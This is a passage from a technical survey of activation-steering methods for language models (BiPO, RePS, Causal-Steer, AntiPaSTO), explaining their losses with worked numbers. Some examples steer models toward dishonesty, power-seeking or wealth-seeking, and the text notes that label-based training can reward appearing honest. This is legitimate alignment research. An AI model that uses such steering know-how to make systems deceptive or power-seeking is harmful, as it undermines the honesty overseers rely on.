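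Clark calls this a gap between "separable" and "controllable" directions, and argues that finding controllable ones requires training. As evidence, activation addition scored 0.0 on the moral dilemmas with Gemma 3 1B and changed none of the answers about honesty. But it also changed none of the answers to the unrelated control questions, and the test only used coefficients of −1, 0 and 1. A vector that changes no answers may be too weak, so these results don't show that its direction was wrong.

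### Running the same text with and without an adapter

Writing style is harder to capture with a one-word change. The difference between the mean hidden states of legal letters and casual chats, for example, would reflect legal content as well as formality. The usual solution is a parallel corpus, in which every text appears in both styles with the same content, but such corpora are expensive to make.

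Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, keep the text the same and change the model instead. Their method, developed at Zhejiang University, has five steps:

1. Collect formal and informal texts, which don't have to cover the same topics.
2. Train a low-rank adapter on each group. An additional contrastive loss pulls the representations of texts in the same style together and pushes those in different styles apart.
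3. Run each formal text d through the model with and without the formal adapter, and subtract: Δv(d) = f(with adapter, d) − f(without adapter, d). Here f is the average output of a layer's feed-forward block over the tokens of the answer. Do the same for the informal texts with the informal adapter, and reverse the sign.
4. Keep only the eight main directions in which these differences vary, then take their geometric median, which is less sensitive to outliers than the mean.
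5. Scale the result to length one and add it to the original model, multiplied by α.

The adapters are used only for measurement, and the finished intervention is a fixed vector. Because the same text goes through both versions of the model, its topic should largely cancel out. But anything else the adapter learned from its training data does not cancel. Wang and colleagues found this problem in a competing method that blends the weights of two adapters. Its answers were about 100 tokens long, similar to its training texts, while other methods produced about 500. The contrastive loss and the eight-direction filter are meant to keep such traits out of the vector.

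Their main experiment steered Qwen 2.5 7B between explanations for beginners and explanations for specialists. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of the answers from 1 to 10:

| Method | Difficulty when steered towards complex | Difficulty when steered towards simple |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.42 | 2.77 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 8.24 | 3.01 |
| Without the with/without subtraction | 7.90 | 2.85 |
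| Using only the last token | 4.26 | 4.73 |
| One adapter, trained only on simple answers | 8.40 | 2.80 |
| Difference in means, averaged over all answer tokens | 8.00 | 2.85 |

The subtraction that motivates the method adds about half a point when steering towards complex answers and almost nothing when steering towards simple ones. Averaging over tokens matters much more, and a plain difference-in-means vector that also uses this averaging performs nearly as well as the full method. Three human annotators saw a larger gap when they compared three methods on 50 questions. They chose the full method's complex answer as best in 65% of cases, against 23% for the difference in means.

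The poor result for the last token doesn't refute Clark's choice of position, because Wang and colleagues read the last token of a finished answer, after the model has made all its stylistic choices. Clark reads the end of the prompt, before the model has made any of them.

The one-sided version gives perhaps the most useful result in the table. Its adapter was trained only on simple answers, using ordinary training without a contrastive loss, yet a negative coefficient made the answers more complex. The unmodified model can evidently serve as the other half of the contrast, so a developer may not need any examples of the opposite style.

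The method's other two tests, on formality and toxicity, provide less evidence about whether it can work without parallel data, because both used texts from parallel corpora. GPT-4.1 rewrote each pair as two answers to one question, with instructions to keep their meaning consistent. The method does not use the pairing, but the two groups of texts still cover the same topics, which removes much of the difficulty it was designed to overcome.

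### Building pairs from a model's own mistakes

Many tasks already have datasets with answer keys, which *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) turns into steering vectors without new prompts. The method runs the model on the training questions and collects the ones it gets wrong. If the model answers "London" when asked for the capital of France, the positive text is the question followed by "Paris" and the negative text is the question followed by "London". The steering vector is the mean difference between the model's activations on the positive and negative texts at the last token. Two models can get different vectors from the same dataset because they make different mistakes.

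Cui and Chen also tried two looser contrasts:

- **All chosen answers.** Questions with the model's correct answers form the positive side, and questions with its incorrect answers form the negative side.
- **Whole questions.** The texts include every answer option but no answer. The positive side contains the questions the model got right, and the negative side those it got wrong.

Neither produces true contrast pairs, because the two sides contain different questions. A question about the colour of a tiger might be paired with one about France. It isn't obvious what a vector made from whole questions represents, other than something about which questions are easy for the model. This vector still gave the best results of the three on moral judgement.

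The experiments covered 18 multiple-choice tasks and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Vectors made from the models' chosen answers increased accuracy by 10.1% on tests of social bias, 5.2% on morality and 34.8% on alignment, which included one test of truthfulness and one of sycophancy. They didn't reliably increase accuracy on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, which is consistent with Bas and Novak's conclusion that steering can't supply knowledge. The whole process took less than two minutes for a dataset of 4,000 questions.

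A weakness of the automation is that it optimises only what the answer key measures. A search on separate validation questions chooses the layer and coefficient that give the highest accuracy on the task. It chose coefficients as high as 32 for sycophancy and 8 for truthfulness. These tasks had the largest gains but also the worst off-target effects, as accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell by an average of 21 and 13 percentage points respectively. When Cui and Chen limited the coefficient to 5, the drop averaged 9%.

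An answer key can also leave it unclear what steering has improved. In one of the bias questions, a man in a wheelchair and a man with a notebook visit a lawyer, and the model is asked who understood the discussion. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the text. If a model's mistaken answers often name a person in such cases, the vector may partly represent a general preference for declining to answer. Steering still helped when Cui and Chen removed the answer options and had GPT-4o grade free-form answers, so a mere preference for certain answer letters is unlikely to explain the improvement. However, the model could still be declining more often.

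### What supervision remains

Each of these methods avoids some of the labelling, but all of them need information about which behaviour is wanted:

| Method | What identifies the two sides | Source of the responses | What guides the remaining choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | A labelled answer for each question | Answer letters | Effect on labelled questions |
| RePS | A description of the concept | GPT-4o mini | Scores from a model judge |
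| *Causal-Steer* | The style of each text | Existing texts, some rewritten by GPT-4.1 | Style scores for different layers |
| *Painless Activation Steering* | An answer key | The key and the model's own choices | Accuracy on validation questions |
| *AntiPaSTO* | Two words in a template | None | A small validation set for the sign |

"No hand labels" can therefore mean several things. In RePS, another model does the writing and judging. Cui and Chen call *Painless Activation Steering* "human-independent", but it uses labels that people made when they wrote the benchmark. *Causal-Steer* doesn't need matched pairs, but the style of every training text must be known. Only *AntiPaSTO* trains without any judgement about which answer is better, though it still requires several other decisions.

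Contrast pairs require a developer to name the axis and write the template. If the names are "honest" and "dishonest", the vector depends on what the model associates with those words. A model may associate "You are dishonest" more with villains in fiction than with the subtle deception that worries a developer. The rest of the template also affects the vector, as Braun's seven prompt types showed.

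These projects chose layers in different ways. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and picked the best ones using the same 50 questions they reported results on, which may slightly inflate those results. Wang and colleagues tested different blocks of neighbouring layers, penalised repetitive output, and chose layers 18 to 23. Clark always reads the hidden states 90% of the way through the model, but the project also included more than 2,400 training runs on small models.

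Labelled data determines which steering direction is positive. Clark's training objective only requires the two directions to be opposite, so α = 1 can mean honest or dishonest depending on the random seed, and the paper's examples include both. A small validation set then shows which one it means. This adds only one bit of information, but whoever supplies it has to know what an honest answer looks like.

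RePS receives more feedback than its 72 pairs per concept suggest. Wu and colleagues tuned the training settings over roughly 1,000 runs, using a model judge to score the answers for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. For each concept, they then used the judge's scores on five instructions to select the coefficient and tested it on five others. Any systematic error in the judge would affect both the selection and the final score. For models with more than 4 billion parameters, Clark reports the best result of an exploratory search, so labelled moral dilemmas helped to select the adapter, although they were not used to train it.

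Whether this remaining supervision matters depends on why someone wants to avoid labels. If the aim is to save money, a model judge or an existing answer key is enough. Clark instead wants to steer future models whose answers people can't reliably evaluate. Nobody can write an answer key for these cases, and labels on the answers could be wrong. Training on those labels could reward a model for appearing honest.

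Incomplete contrast pairs might replace hand-labelled data, since a developer could fix the sign and check the adapter on easy questions, then use it on hard ones. This relies on the assumption that the same direction governs honesty on easy and hard questions, rather than on labels. Clark's tests moved from template sentences to moral dilemmas, a considerable change of setting, but people could annotate those dilemmas.

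## Which training objectives tie the effect to the coefficient?

What an intervention should do at a coefficient of 0.5 or 2 depends on the training objective, or loss, a number that gradient descent lowers by adjusting the vector or adapter. Contrast pairs supply the two texts but don't determine the intended effect at each coefficient. A loss can directly shape behaviour only at the coefficients where the training program computes it.

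### Language modelling at a single strength

The ordinary objective for training language models also works for steering. To steer towards "terms related to apple trees", the trainer takes an instruction x and a response y that mentions apple trees, adds the vector to the hidden states, and computes

L(v) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁; h + αv)

The sum runs over the tokens of the response. Each term is small if the steered model gives that token a high probability, given the tokens before it. Early work kept α = 1 throughout training.

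The program then never computes h + 2v or h − v. Suppose the model must choose between a token about apple trees and an ordinary one, and two vectors, A and B, change the first token's score advantage by 2.2α and 4.4α − 2.2α² respectively. The second formula stands in for the nonlinear layers above the intervention. The probability of the apple-tree token is then:

| α | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
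| −1 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Both vectors have the same training loss, −log 0.90 ≈ 0.11. But vector A gives ordered control over the whole range, while doubling the coefficient of vector B cancels its effect.

Longer training at α = 1 favours curves like B's. If α = 1.1 gave a lower loss, gradient descent could get the same improvement by making v 10% longer. A fully trained vector has no such improvements left, so at α = 1 the probability of the training texts is at a local peak or on a plateau, and raising the coefficient slightly doesn't increase it. In practice, training usually stops earlier, so a larger coefficient may still help.

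### BiPO: one vector, two coefficients

*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), which trains the same vector at α = 1 and α = −1.

BiPO was designed to address a failure of contrastive activation addition. In one test, Llama 2 was given a question about secretly keeping buried gold, with the letter for keeping it appended and the wealth-seeking vector added. The model went on to recommend honesty. In the BiPO paper's data on harmful requests, the continuation contradicted the chosen letter in every training example. Panickssery and colleagues had found that the model typically justified the letter, but this evidently fails when the letter stands for something the model normally refuses. BiPO therefore trains on complete responses, where r_T shows the target behaviour and r_O shows the opposite.

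The loss comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for fine-tuning models on pairs of better and worse responses. DPO compares the new model with the original, called the reference model. A response earns a reward of β log(p_new/p_old), and the loss falls as the better response's reward rises above the worse one's. In BiPO, the new model is the old one with αv added to its hidden states. Let p_α be its probabilities and p₀ those of the unsteered model. The change in the gap between the two responses is

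G(α) = log [p_α(r_T)/p₀(r_T)] − log [p_α(r_O)/p₀(r_O)]

and the loss is

L = −log σ(αβG(α)), with α = 1 or −1

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a constant separate from the steering coefficient, set to 0.1 in these experiments. At α = 1, the loss falls when steering makes r_T more probable relative to r_O. At α = −1, the minus sign reverses the two terms of G, so r_O becomes the winning response and r_T the losing one.

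Take a pair in which the unsteered model gives the target response a log-probability of −40 and the opposite response −30:

| | Unsteered | α = 1 | α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p(r_T) | −40 | −34 | −43 |
| log p(r_O) | −30 | −33 | −29 |
| G(α) | 0 | 6 − (−3) = 9 | −3 − 1 = −4 |
| αβG(α) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Both signs lower the loss from its starting value of log 2, or 0.69. The training program draws one of the two signs at random for each batch, so over many batches v has to work in both directions. (Wu and colleagues write the draw as U(−1, +1), which looks like a continuous range, but the original algorithm uses only the two endpoints.)

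BiPO's loss rewards improvement over the unsteered model, even if the target response remains less probable than the opposite one. In the positive result, the target response still has the lower log-probability at α = 1, at −34 against −33.

The negative half of the loss may also add less than it seems to. For small shifts, G(α) is roughly proportional to α, so αG(α) is roughly proportional to α², and the two halves of the loss, at α = 1 and α = −1, are about equal. Training in both directions matters only where the model responds unevenly to them, as in the table.

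Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, used an early objective that does require a flip. Their prompts have a correct next token c and a wrong one w, such as "Italy" and "France" after "Rome is in". With s_α for the steered model's scores, the loss is

max(0, s₁(w) − s₁(c) + m) + max(0, s₋₁(c) − s₋₁(w) + m)

This loss reaches zero only if "Italy" leads by at least the margin m at α = 1 and "France" leads by at least m at α = −1. If steering with α = −1 only cuts Italy's lead from 2 to 0.5, the second term is still 1.5 when m = 1. BiPO would already reward the same change.

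The objective has two further terms, one penalising changes in the next-token distribution at either sign of the coefficient and the other favouring interventions that act in few places. BiPO has no comparable penalty for off-target effects. Stoehr and colleagues applied their objective to vectors and also to an intervention that only rescales existing hidden states, multiplying each by 1 + αa, where a is a learned number. For a 19-token prompt on GPT-2-XL, rescaling needs 912 parameters, compared with about 1.46 million for separate vectors at the same places. The tests covered only two synthetic tasks with single-token answers, and the objective does not constrain the effect at strengths between or beyond the two used in training.

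### RePS: using the original model differently

RePS, the method Wu and colleagues introduced, keeps the preference pairs but changes how the loss uses the unsteered model. It builds on SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length, so that a long response doesn't score worse merely for having more tokens. Write y_c for the response that contains the concept, y for the ordinary response, and |y| for the number of tokens in y. The positive half of the loss is −log σ(Δ₊), where

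Δ₊ = (β₊/|y_c|) log p_α(y_c) − (1/|y|) log p_α(y)

β₊ = max(log p₀(y) − log p₀(y_c), 1)

The weight β₊ is large when the unsteered model assigns a much lower probability to the concept response than to the ordinary one. For example, the training data includes a response about fixed assets in finance that keeps mentioning enzymes.

RePS still uses the original model to compute a weight, so it is not entirely reference-free. Both BiPO and RePS use the gap between the two responses' likelihoods under the original model. BiPO subtracts this gap, so an unlikely response only needs to improve on its starting likelihood, whereas RePS turns the gap into a multiplier, so an unlikely response gets more weight.

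The pair from the BiPO table shows how much this matters. Let r_T be the concept response and r_O the ordinary one, each 20 tokens long. The starting gap is 10, so β₊ = 10. At the same positive strength as before, the average log-probabilities per token are −1.70 and −1.65, which gives

Δ₊ = 10 × (−1.70) + 1.65 = −15.35

and a loss of about 15.35. BiPO gave this result a loss of 0.34. To bring Δ₊ up to zero with the ordinary response unchanged, steering would have to raise the concept response to −0.165 per token, or a typical token probability of 85% instead of 18%.

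When Δ₊ is this negative, −log σ(Δ₊) is almost equal to −Δ₊. The positive half is then roughly 10 times the language-modelling loss on the concept response, plus a much weaker term that penalizes the ordinary response. With weights as large as the formula implies, RePS should find directions similar to those from plain language modelling. Wu and colleagues found high cosine similarity between RePS and language-modelling vectors for the same concept.

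The vectors still behaved differently when the coefficient was too large. A RePS vector for enjoyable experiences produced strings of joyful phrases, while its language-modelling counterpart produced mostly commas and repeated short words. The judge model's fluency scores followed similar trends for both methods, so they did little to reveal the difference.

The negative half of RePS makes y the winning response, with its own weight, which is usually 1. For a vector, this half involves no negative coefficient. It removes the steering direction from the hidden state instead:

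h ← h − [max(0, h·v)/‖v‖²] v

If v = (0, 1), the state (2, 1) becomes (2, 0), and (−1, −2) is unchanged because it has no positive component along v. The amount removed depends on the state, whereas a negative coefficient would subtract the same amount from both.

This asymmetry suits topics such as apple trees, which a response can leave out but which have no opposite. For an axis such as honesty, removing the direction stops at neutral and doesn't train the dishonest side. Wu and colleagues later used negative coefficients to suppress concepts, although their vectors had not been trained with them. Adapters and ReFT edits have no single direction to remove, so RePS trains them with negative coefficients.

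### Does the reference model hold back strong steering?

Wu and colleagues think BiPO is unsuitable for drastic steering because it compares the steered model with the unsteered one. Their example is a model that brings up the Golden Gate Bridge in answers to programming questions. The unsteered model assigns very low probability to such answers, and the researchers argue that a loss tied to that model tends to keep the steered one near its original probabilities.

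The formula supports a narrower version of this claim. The unsteered probabilities are constants, so they affect how soon a given pair's gradient on v shrinks, but not its direction. Suppose the bridge answer starts 100 log units below the ordinary one, and steering has closed 40 of them. The input to BiPO's σ is then 0.1 × 40 = 4, and the gradient has fallen to under 2% of its maximum, even though the bridge answer is still 60 log units below the ordinary one. Without the reference terms, the input would be 0.1 × (−60) = −6, and the gradient would be near full strength.

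When both responses are plausible from the start, the gap is small and the two versions of the loss are nearly the same. This could explain why BiPO worked for Cao and colleagues, who steered traits such as power-seeking, but did poorly for Wu and colleagues, who inserted unrelated topics.

Wu and colleagues also cite an experiment on Google's Gemini models as evidence that BiPO is less effective on production-sized systems. Alex Turner, lead author of the activation-addition paper, and Mark Kurzeja reported it in 2025 and called the result "largely negative". They trained vectors on multiple-choice answers to 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

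On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, while putting the same 256 questions in the prompt raised it by about 4. On the upgraded model, the vector still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%. But the prompt with 256 examples reached 95%, and a low-rank adapter did at least as well, so the project ended.

The vector still worked, but the upgraded model had become much better at learning from examples in its prompt. The experiment is weak evidence about truthfulness in general because the researchers came to doubt that TruthfulQA measures it. It also compared accuracy at chosen strengths, which doesn't test whether behaviour changes gradually with strength.

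One of its side results is that BiPO and ordinary DPO, which trains only the positive direction, had similar effects on benchmark scores over a range of vector lengths. The researchers recommended the simpler DPO. The similarity fits the small-shift calculation above, since the researchers typically set the vector's length to about 5% of the hidden state's. Wu and colleagues tried dropping the negative half of RePS but kept it after comparing performance. The two findings don't conflict, because the negative half of RePS removes a direction instead of reversing it.

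BiPO can be used on large models. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used it to make the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 seek or avoid a relationship with the user, and found that middle layers were the most effective. Like power-seeking, relationship-seeking is a trait with a plausible opposite.

### Drawing the coefficient at random

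Wu and colleagues also changed the coefficients used in training. Instead of keeping α = 1, their program draws it from a list, a technique they call factor sampling. They used it with both RePS and the language-modelling loss:

| Intervention | Coefficients in training | Coefficients tried afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vector, Gemma 2 | 2 to 20, in steps of 2 | 2 to 50 |
| Vector, Gemma 3 | 20 to 200, in steps of 20 | 20 to 400 |
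| LoRA or ReFT | 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2 | 0.2 to 5 |
| BiPO | 1 | 0.4 to 10 |

(For negative steering, the program puts a minus sign in front of the drawn value.)

The ranges differ because hidden states differ in length. Wu and colleagues found that their learned vectors were typically 20 to 30 units long, and chose coefficients that make the shift αv about as long as the hidden states it modifies. For example, a coefficient of 10 and a vector of length 25 give a shift of length 250.

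In an ablation in the paper's appendix, steering scores varied significantly more across hyperparameter-tuning runs without sampling than across runs with it. The runs differed in settings such as learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, so sampling made training less sensitive to those choices. The ablation doesn't show that behaviour became steadier as the coefficient changed. The tuning set also contained only three concepts. In a separate check, three runs with identical settings but different random seeds had similar score distributions, and their best scores differed by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 2.

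Compared with a constant α = 1, sampling α from 2 to 20 makes the coefficient vary and also makes it 11 times as large on average. The larger size could matter by itself. AdamW, the optimiser used here, changes each entry of v by roughly the learning rate at each update, regardless of the gradient's size, so an update moves the hidden state about ten times as far when v is multiplied by 10. Training is short enough for this to matter, with only 72 updates (72 pairs in batches of 12, for 12 epochs).

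The comparison with BiPO has the same problem, because Wu and colleagues trained BiPO's vectors only at a coefficient of 1. On one Gemma 2 test, BiPO scored 0.199 and language modelling with sampled coefficients scored 0.663. In an earlier study, however, language modelling with a constant coefficient of 1 had scored 0.072. BiPO's poor result may be due more to the fixed coefficient than to the reference model. A fair test would train BiPO with sampled coefficients, or RePS with a fixed one.

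### Learning the coefficient

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the coefficient α together with the vector v. The aim is to avoid the search that usually follows training, in which an operator generates hundreds of responses to find a good coefficient for each new vector.

Only the product αv reaches the model, so learning α doesn't make new interventions possible. It changes how training proceeds. In one update, the shift αv changes by

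(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

A large α amplifies the effect of any change in v, and a long v amplifies the effect of any change in α. Bao and colleagues require that all three terms neither explode nor vanish as the model's width n grows. They conclude that the two learning rates should scale inversely, so if the rate for α grows like √n, the rate for v should shrink like 1/√n. They start with a random v of roughly constant length and set α to a constant times √n. For a width of 2,500 and a constant of 8, α starts at 400.

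Experiments on models with 2 to 32 billion parameters supported a large starting coefficient and a higher learning rate for α than for v, though the results remained sensitive to both. These settings are tuned once for each layer of a model and can then be reused for every later vector.

This method draws no random coefficients, yet on most tests it did slightly better than sampling followed by a search. Evidently, a large enough coefficient and suitable learning rates can produce a strong vector without varying α.

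Joint training works with either the language-modelling loss or the SimPO-style preference loss. Bao and colleagues also use it to train prompt-only vectors, which are applied to just a few tokens of the user's prompt and none of the response. The best general choice was the first two and last two tokens. The loss still covers the whole response, but the vector influences the response only through attention to the altered prompt tokens. On a short arithmetic test, prompt-only vectors lowered accuracy by 18 to 29 percentage points, compared with 68 to 90 for vectors added at every token.

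Bao and colleagues found that steering all tokens and steering only four prompt tokens work through different mechanisms and have different best directions. An operator therefore can't simply apply an existing all-token vector to those four, and the trainer has to restrict the positions during training.

Learning the coefficient is less suited to adjustable strength, because the loss at each update uses only the current α and training ends with one recommended strength. If training converges fully, that strength is locally optimal for the training texts, as with vector B. Bao and colleagues note that these texts reflect only the presence of the concept, not the trade-off between including it and following the instruction. They tested all-token vectors at 80% and 50% of the learned strength, but this didn't resolve the trade-off between keeping benchmark accuracy and withstanding prompts that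 tell the model to avoid the concept.

### Why more coefficients do not produce order

Factor sampling trains the intervention at many strengths but uses the same target text for all of them. Training rewards the full apple-tree response at α = 2 just as it does at α = 20. No term in the loss compares the two strengths or requires the larger one to have more effect.

Suppose a target has a single token, and three hypothetical interventions give it these probabilities:

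| Intervention | α = 2 | α = 10 | α = 20 | Average language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Out of order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Flat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

Only the gradual intervention gives useful control over strength, but it has the highest loss. The intervention with the lowest loss reaches its full effect at the smallest positive coefficient. RePS also favors this kind of intervention, because the positive half of its objective prefers the same response at every positive coefficient. With adapters, RePS also samples negative coefficients, which adds a requirement about the direction of the effect, but the target is the same at every negative coefficient.

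A vector can't easily act as a perfect switch, because its shift at α = 2 is only a tenth of its shift at α = 20. Some gradual change therefore comes from the form of the intervention, even though the loss works against it. The intervention's form can also produce gradual change beyond the trained strengths. Cao and colleagues trained a power-seeking vector only at α = 1 and −1, then applied it to a Llama 2 model and asked whether it would want to be President of the United States. At 1, the model spoke of a "coveted position" and its sacrifices, and at 2 it said it would definitely want the job. At −1 it declined, and at −2 it declined more emphatically. The stronger answers at 2 and −2 were extrapolation, though this is only one example.

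One way to make the loss itself favour stronger effects at larger coefficients is to pair each coefficient with a text of matching intensity, such as one passing mention of apple trees at α = 2 and a whole paragraph about them at α = 20. The training data for BiPO and RePS are not graded in this way. Another way is to compare the model's outputs at different coefficients and penalise them when they are in the wrong order, as Clark's *AntiPaSTO* does.

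## How can an adapter be trained to push behaviour in two opposite directions?

Clark's *AntiPaSTO* runs the model at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 during training and compares the results, so its loss can require the positive and negative coefficients to have opposite effects. It combines an unusual adapter with a loss on hidden states and two penalties on the model's output. Clark released it in January 2026 and revised the paper in May.

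### An adapter that rotates a layer's input

The adapter edits the weight matrices through which the attention and feed-forward blocks write to the residual stream. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits each matrix into three factors, W = USVᵀ. When W acts on an input x, Vᵀ finds the coordinates of x along a set of input directions, which are the columns of V. The diagonal matrix S then scales each coordinate. Each column of U is the output direction paired with one input direction, and the output is the sum of these columns, weighted by the scaled coordinates.

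The adapter works on a limited number of these directions (128 by default) and leaves the others in a fixed matrix, W_res. With the coefficient included, the layer's weights become

W′(α) = U(S + αΔS)R(α)Vᵀ + W_res

Training adjusts ΔS, which changes the strengths, and R(α), which rotates the coordinates before S stretches them. The rotation shifts part of the signal from one input direction's coordinate to another's, so that part leaves along a different output direction. U stays fixed, so the layer's set of output directions does not change.

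The rotation comes from a formula called the Cayley transform:

R(α) = (I − αA/2)(I + αA/2)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and A is a learned matrix that satisfies Aᵀ = −A, which guarantees that R is a pure rotation. Changing the sign of α swaps the plus and minus signs:

R(−α) = (I + αA/2)(I − αA/2)⁻¹

The factors all contain the same matrix A, so their order doesn't matter, and R(α)R(−α) = I. The rotation at −α therefore undoes the rotation at α. At α = 0 there is no rotation, and the layer has its original weights.

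In two dimensions, A contains a single number a, and R(α) turns the coordinates by an angle of 2 arctan(αa/2). Clark sets a limit meant to keep the angle within 60 degrees at α = 1. An adapter at this limit turns the coordinates by 32 degrees at α = 0.5, 98 degrees at α = 2 and 133 degrees at α = 4. Doubling α therefore doesn't double the angle, which stays below 180 degrees however large α becomes.

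Inverse rotations also don't produce exactly opposite shifts. Take an input with coordinates (1, 0) and ignore ΔS:

| α | Coordinates after rotation | Shift from the original |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0.5, −0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 0.87) |

The second coordinate moves in opposite directions, but the first loses half its value in both cases, so the two shifts are 120 degrees apart instead of 180. Smaller rotations come closer to exact opposites, which is one reason for the limit. A steered model uses only one value of α at a time, so it never applies one rotation after the other. The inverse property makes the adapter equally strong in both directions, but the loss still has to train the opposite behaviour.

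Before training, a program chooses which input directions the adapter may rotate. It scores each direction by multiplying its strength in S by how much the inputs vary along it. A third of the chosen directions score highest on the honest prompts, a third on the dishonest prompts and a third on the difference between them.

### A loss on the gap between two prompts

The training data are the incomplete contrast pairs described earlier, which are prompts that differ by a persona word and stop before the model answers. Let h₊(α) and h₋(α) be the hidden states for the honest and dishonest prompts at coefficient α. The reference axis is the gap between them without steering:

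d = h₊(0) − h₋(0)

The loss then measures how steering changes this gap:

δ(α) = [h₊(α) − h₋(α)] − d

The training loss favours an adapter that widens the gap at one sign of α and narrows it at the other. Its main term is the product of two cosine similarities, cos(δ(1), d) × cos(δ(−1), d), where δ(1) and δ(−1) are the changes the adapter produces at α = 1 and α = −1, and d is the direction of the axis. The product is negative when the two changes point opposite ways along the axis, and its best possible value is −1.

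Suppose d = (1, 0) and every change has length 5:

| Case | δ(1) | δ(−1) | Two cosines | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | (4, 3) | (−4, 3) | 0.8 and −0.8 | −0.64 |
| Bad, same side | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad, off the axis | (0, 5) | (0, −5) | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The two changes in the good pair both have a component of 3 in the second coordinate, so they aren't perfectly opposed. The last pair is perfectly opposed but scores zero because it has no component along the honesty axis. Swapping δ(1) and δ(−1) leaves every product unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which sign corresponds to honesty.

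The loss multiplies this product by a second factor, between 0 and 1, which measures how much of each change lies in an eight-dimensional subspace. Clark builds the subspace from directions that meet three conditions: they distinguish the two prompts, the adapter can write to them, and they carry information that the middle layers compute but later layers discard. The last condition reflects a guess that safety training suppresses some of the information the model computes. Without the subspace, an adapter could lower the loss by separating the prompts in dimensions that don't affect the answer.

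Neither factor depends on the size of the changes. If δ(1) and δ(−1) both doubled, the cosines and the share inside the subspace would stay the same. The loss therefore sets the direction of the change at α = 1 but not its strength.

Because the loss measures a gap rather than a shift, only an intervention whose effect depends on the input, such as an adapter, can reduce it directly. A fixed steering vector moves both hidden states by the same amount, so the gap stays the same in the layer where the vector acts, and δ is zero.

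The loss also barely constrains what the adapter does on prompts without a persona. Suppose the honest prompt sits at 1 along the axis, the dishonest one at −1 and a neutral one at 0, and an adapter multiplies the coordinate by 1 + α/2. The gap between the honest and dishonest prompts grows from 2 to 3 at α = 1 and shrinks to 1 at α = −1, so the product of cosines is −1, the best possible value, but the neutral prompt stays at 0 for every α. The method is tested on neutral prompts, so any steering effect there must come from generalisation that the loss doesn't require.

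### A cap on changes to the next token

An adapter could satisfy this loss and still ruin the model's text. Clark therefore limits how much steering may change the next-token probabilities, as measured by total variation. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over the vocabulary. If "Paris" falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and "Berlin" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the total variation is 0.2.

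The limit for each token depends on the unsteered model's uncertainty, or entropy, H:

limit = 0.3 × √(H + 0.1)

Steering may move at most 9.5% of the probability when the model is certain of the next token (H = 0), and at most 31% when H = 1. The penalty is zero within the limit and rises steeply beyond it. When the method combines the penalties, it gives the worst tokens the most weight, so that one incoherent word isn't averaged out by the good ones.

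By the same formula, the cap allows an adapter to reverse a model's choice between "Yes" and "No" only if the first answer had a probability below about 0.75. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, the limit on the change is 0.26, which is enough to reverse the answer. At 0.9, the limit is 0.20, so "Yes" can fall only to 0.70. The cap applies to the training prompts, however, and an adapter can have larger effects on other text.

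The January version of the paper also derives guarantees for whole answers from the cap. One is that the chance of the steered text departing from the unsteered text is at most the sum of the per-token limits. Each limit is at least 0.095, so after 11 tokens the bound is greater than 1 and rules nothing out. Another guarantee is meant to bound perplexity, but a small total variation doesn't do this, because steering can push a rare token's probability almost to zero while moving very little probability overall.

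### The penalty for wrong order

The second penalty makes the comparison between coefficients that BiPO and RePS lack. For a "chosen" text y_c and a "rejected" text y_r, it computes the preference gap

g(α) = log p(y_c) − log p(y_r)

with the adapter set to α. The changes g(1) − g(0) and g(−1) − g(0) must have opposite signs, with some margin. If they don't, the penalty grows with the square of the violation.

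The paper never defines y_c and y_r, the "chosen" and "rejected" texts. In preference training, these words refer to answers that someone has ranked. If the texts were honest and dishonest answers to 800 questions, someone would have had to sort them, and the claim to train without preference labels would be false. However, the pseudocode passes only the two persona prompts to the function that computes g, which suggests that g compares the likelihood of the prompts themselves. On that reading, the template determines which text is which, and the penalty adds no labels beyond the words "honest" and "dishonest". The penalty also allows either order, so it doesn't include a judgement about which side is better.

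But the penalty doesn't constrain answers either. It raises the probability the model assigns to the honest prompt at one sign and the dishonest prompt at the other, which is only indirectly related to whether its answers are truthful. The penalty also covers only three coefficients, so an adapter could satisfy it and still have a weaker effect at α = 2 than at α = 1, or shift behaviour in the wrong direction at α = 0.5.

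Clark found that the penalty makes early training unstable, and so leaves it off for the first half. Applying it from the start reduced the final score from about 15 to below 1.

### Steering F1 and the test on moral dilemmas

Clark tested the adapter on DailyDilemmas, an independent set of 1,360 moral dilemmas. In one, a project manager notices a colleague using company resources for a personal project, and the model must say whether to report it. The dataset marks honesty and responsibility as reasons for "Yes" and avoiding conflict as a reason for "No". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to that of "No", so an answer flips when the score changes sign.

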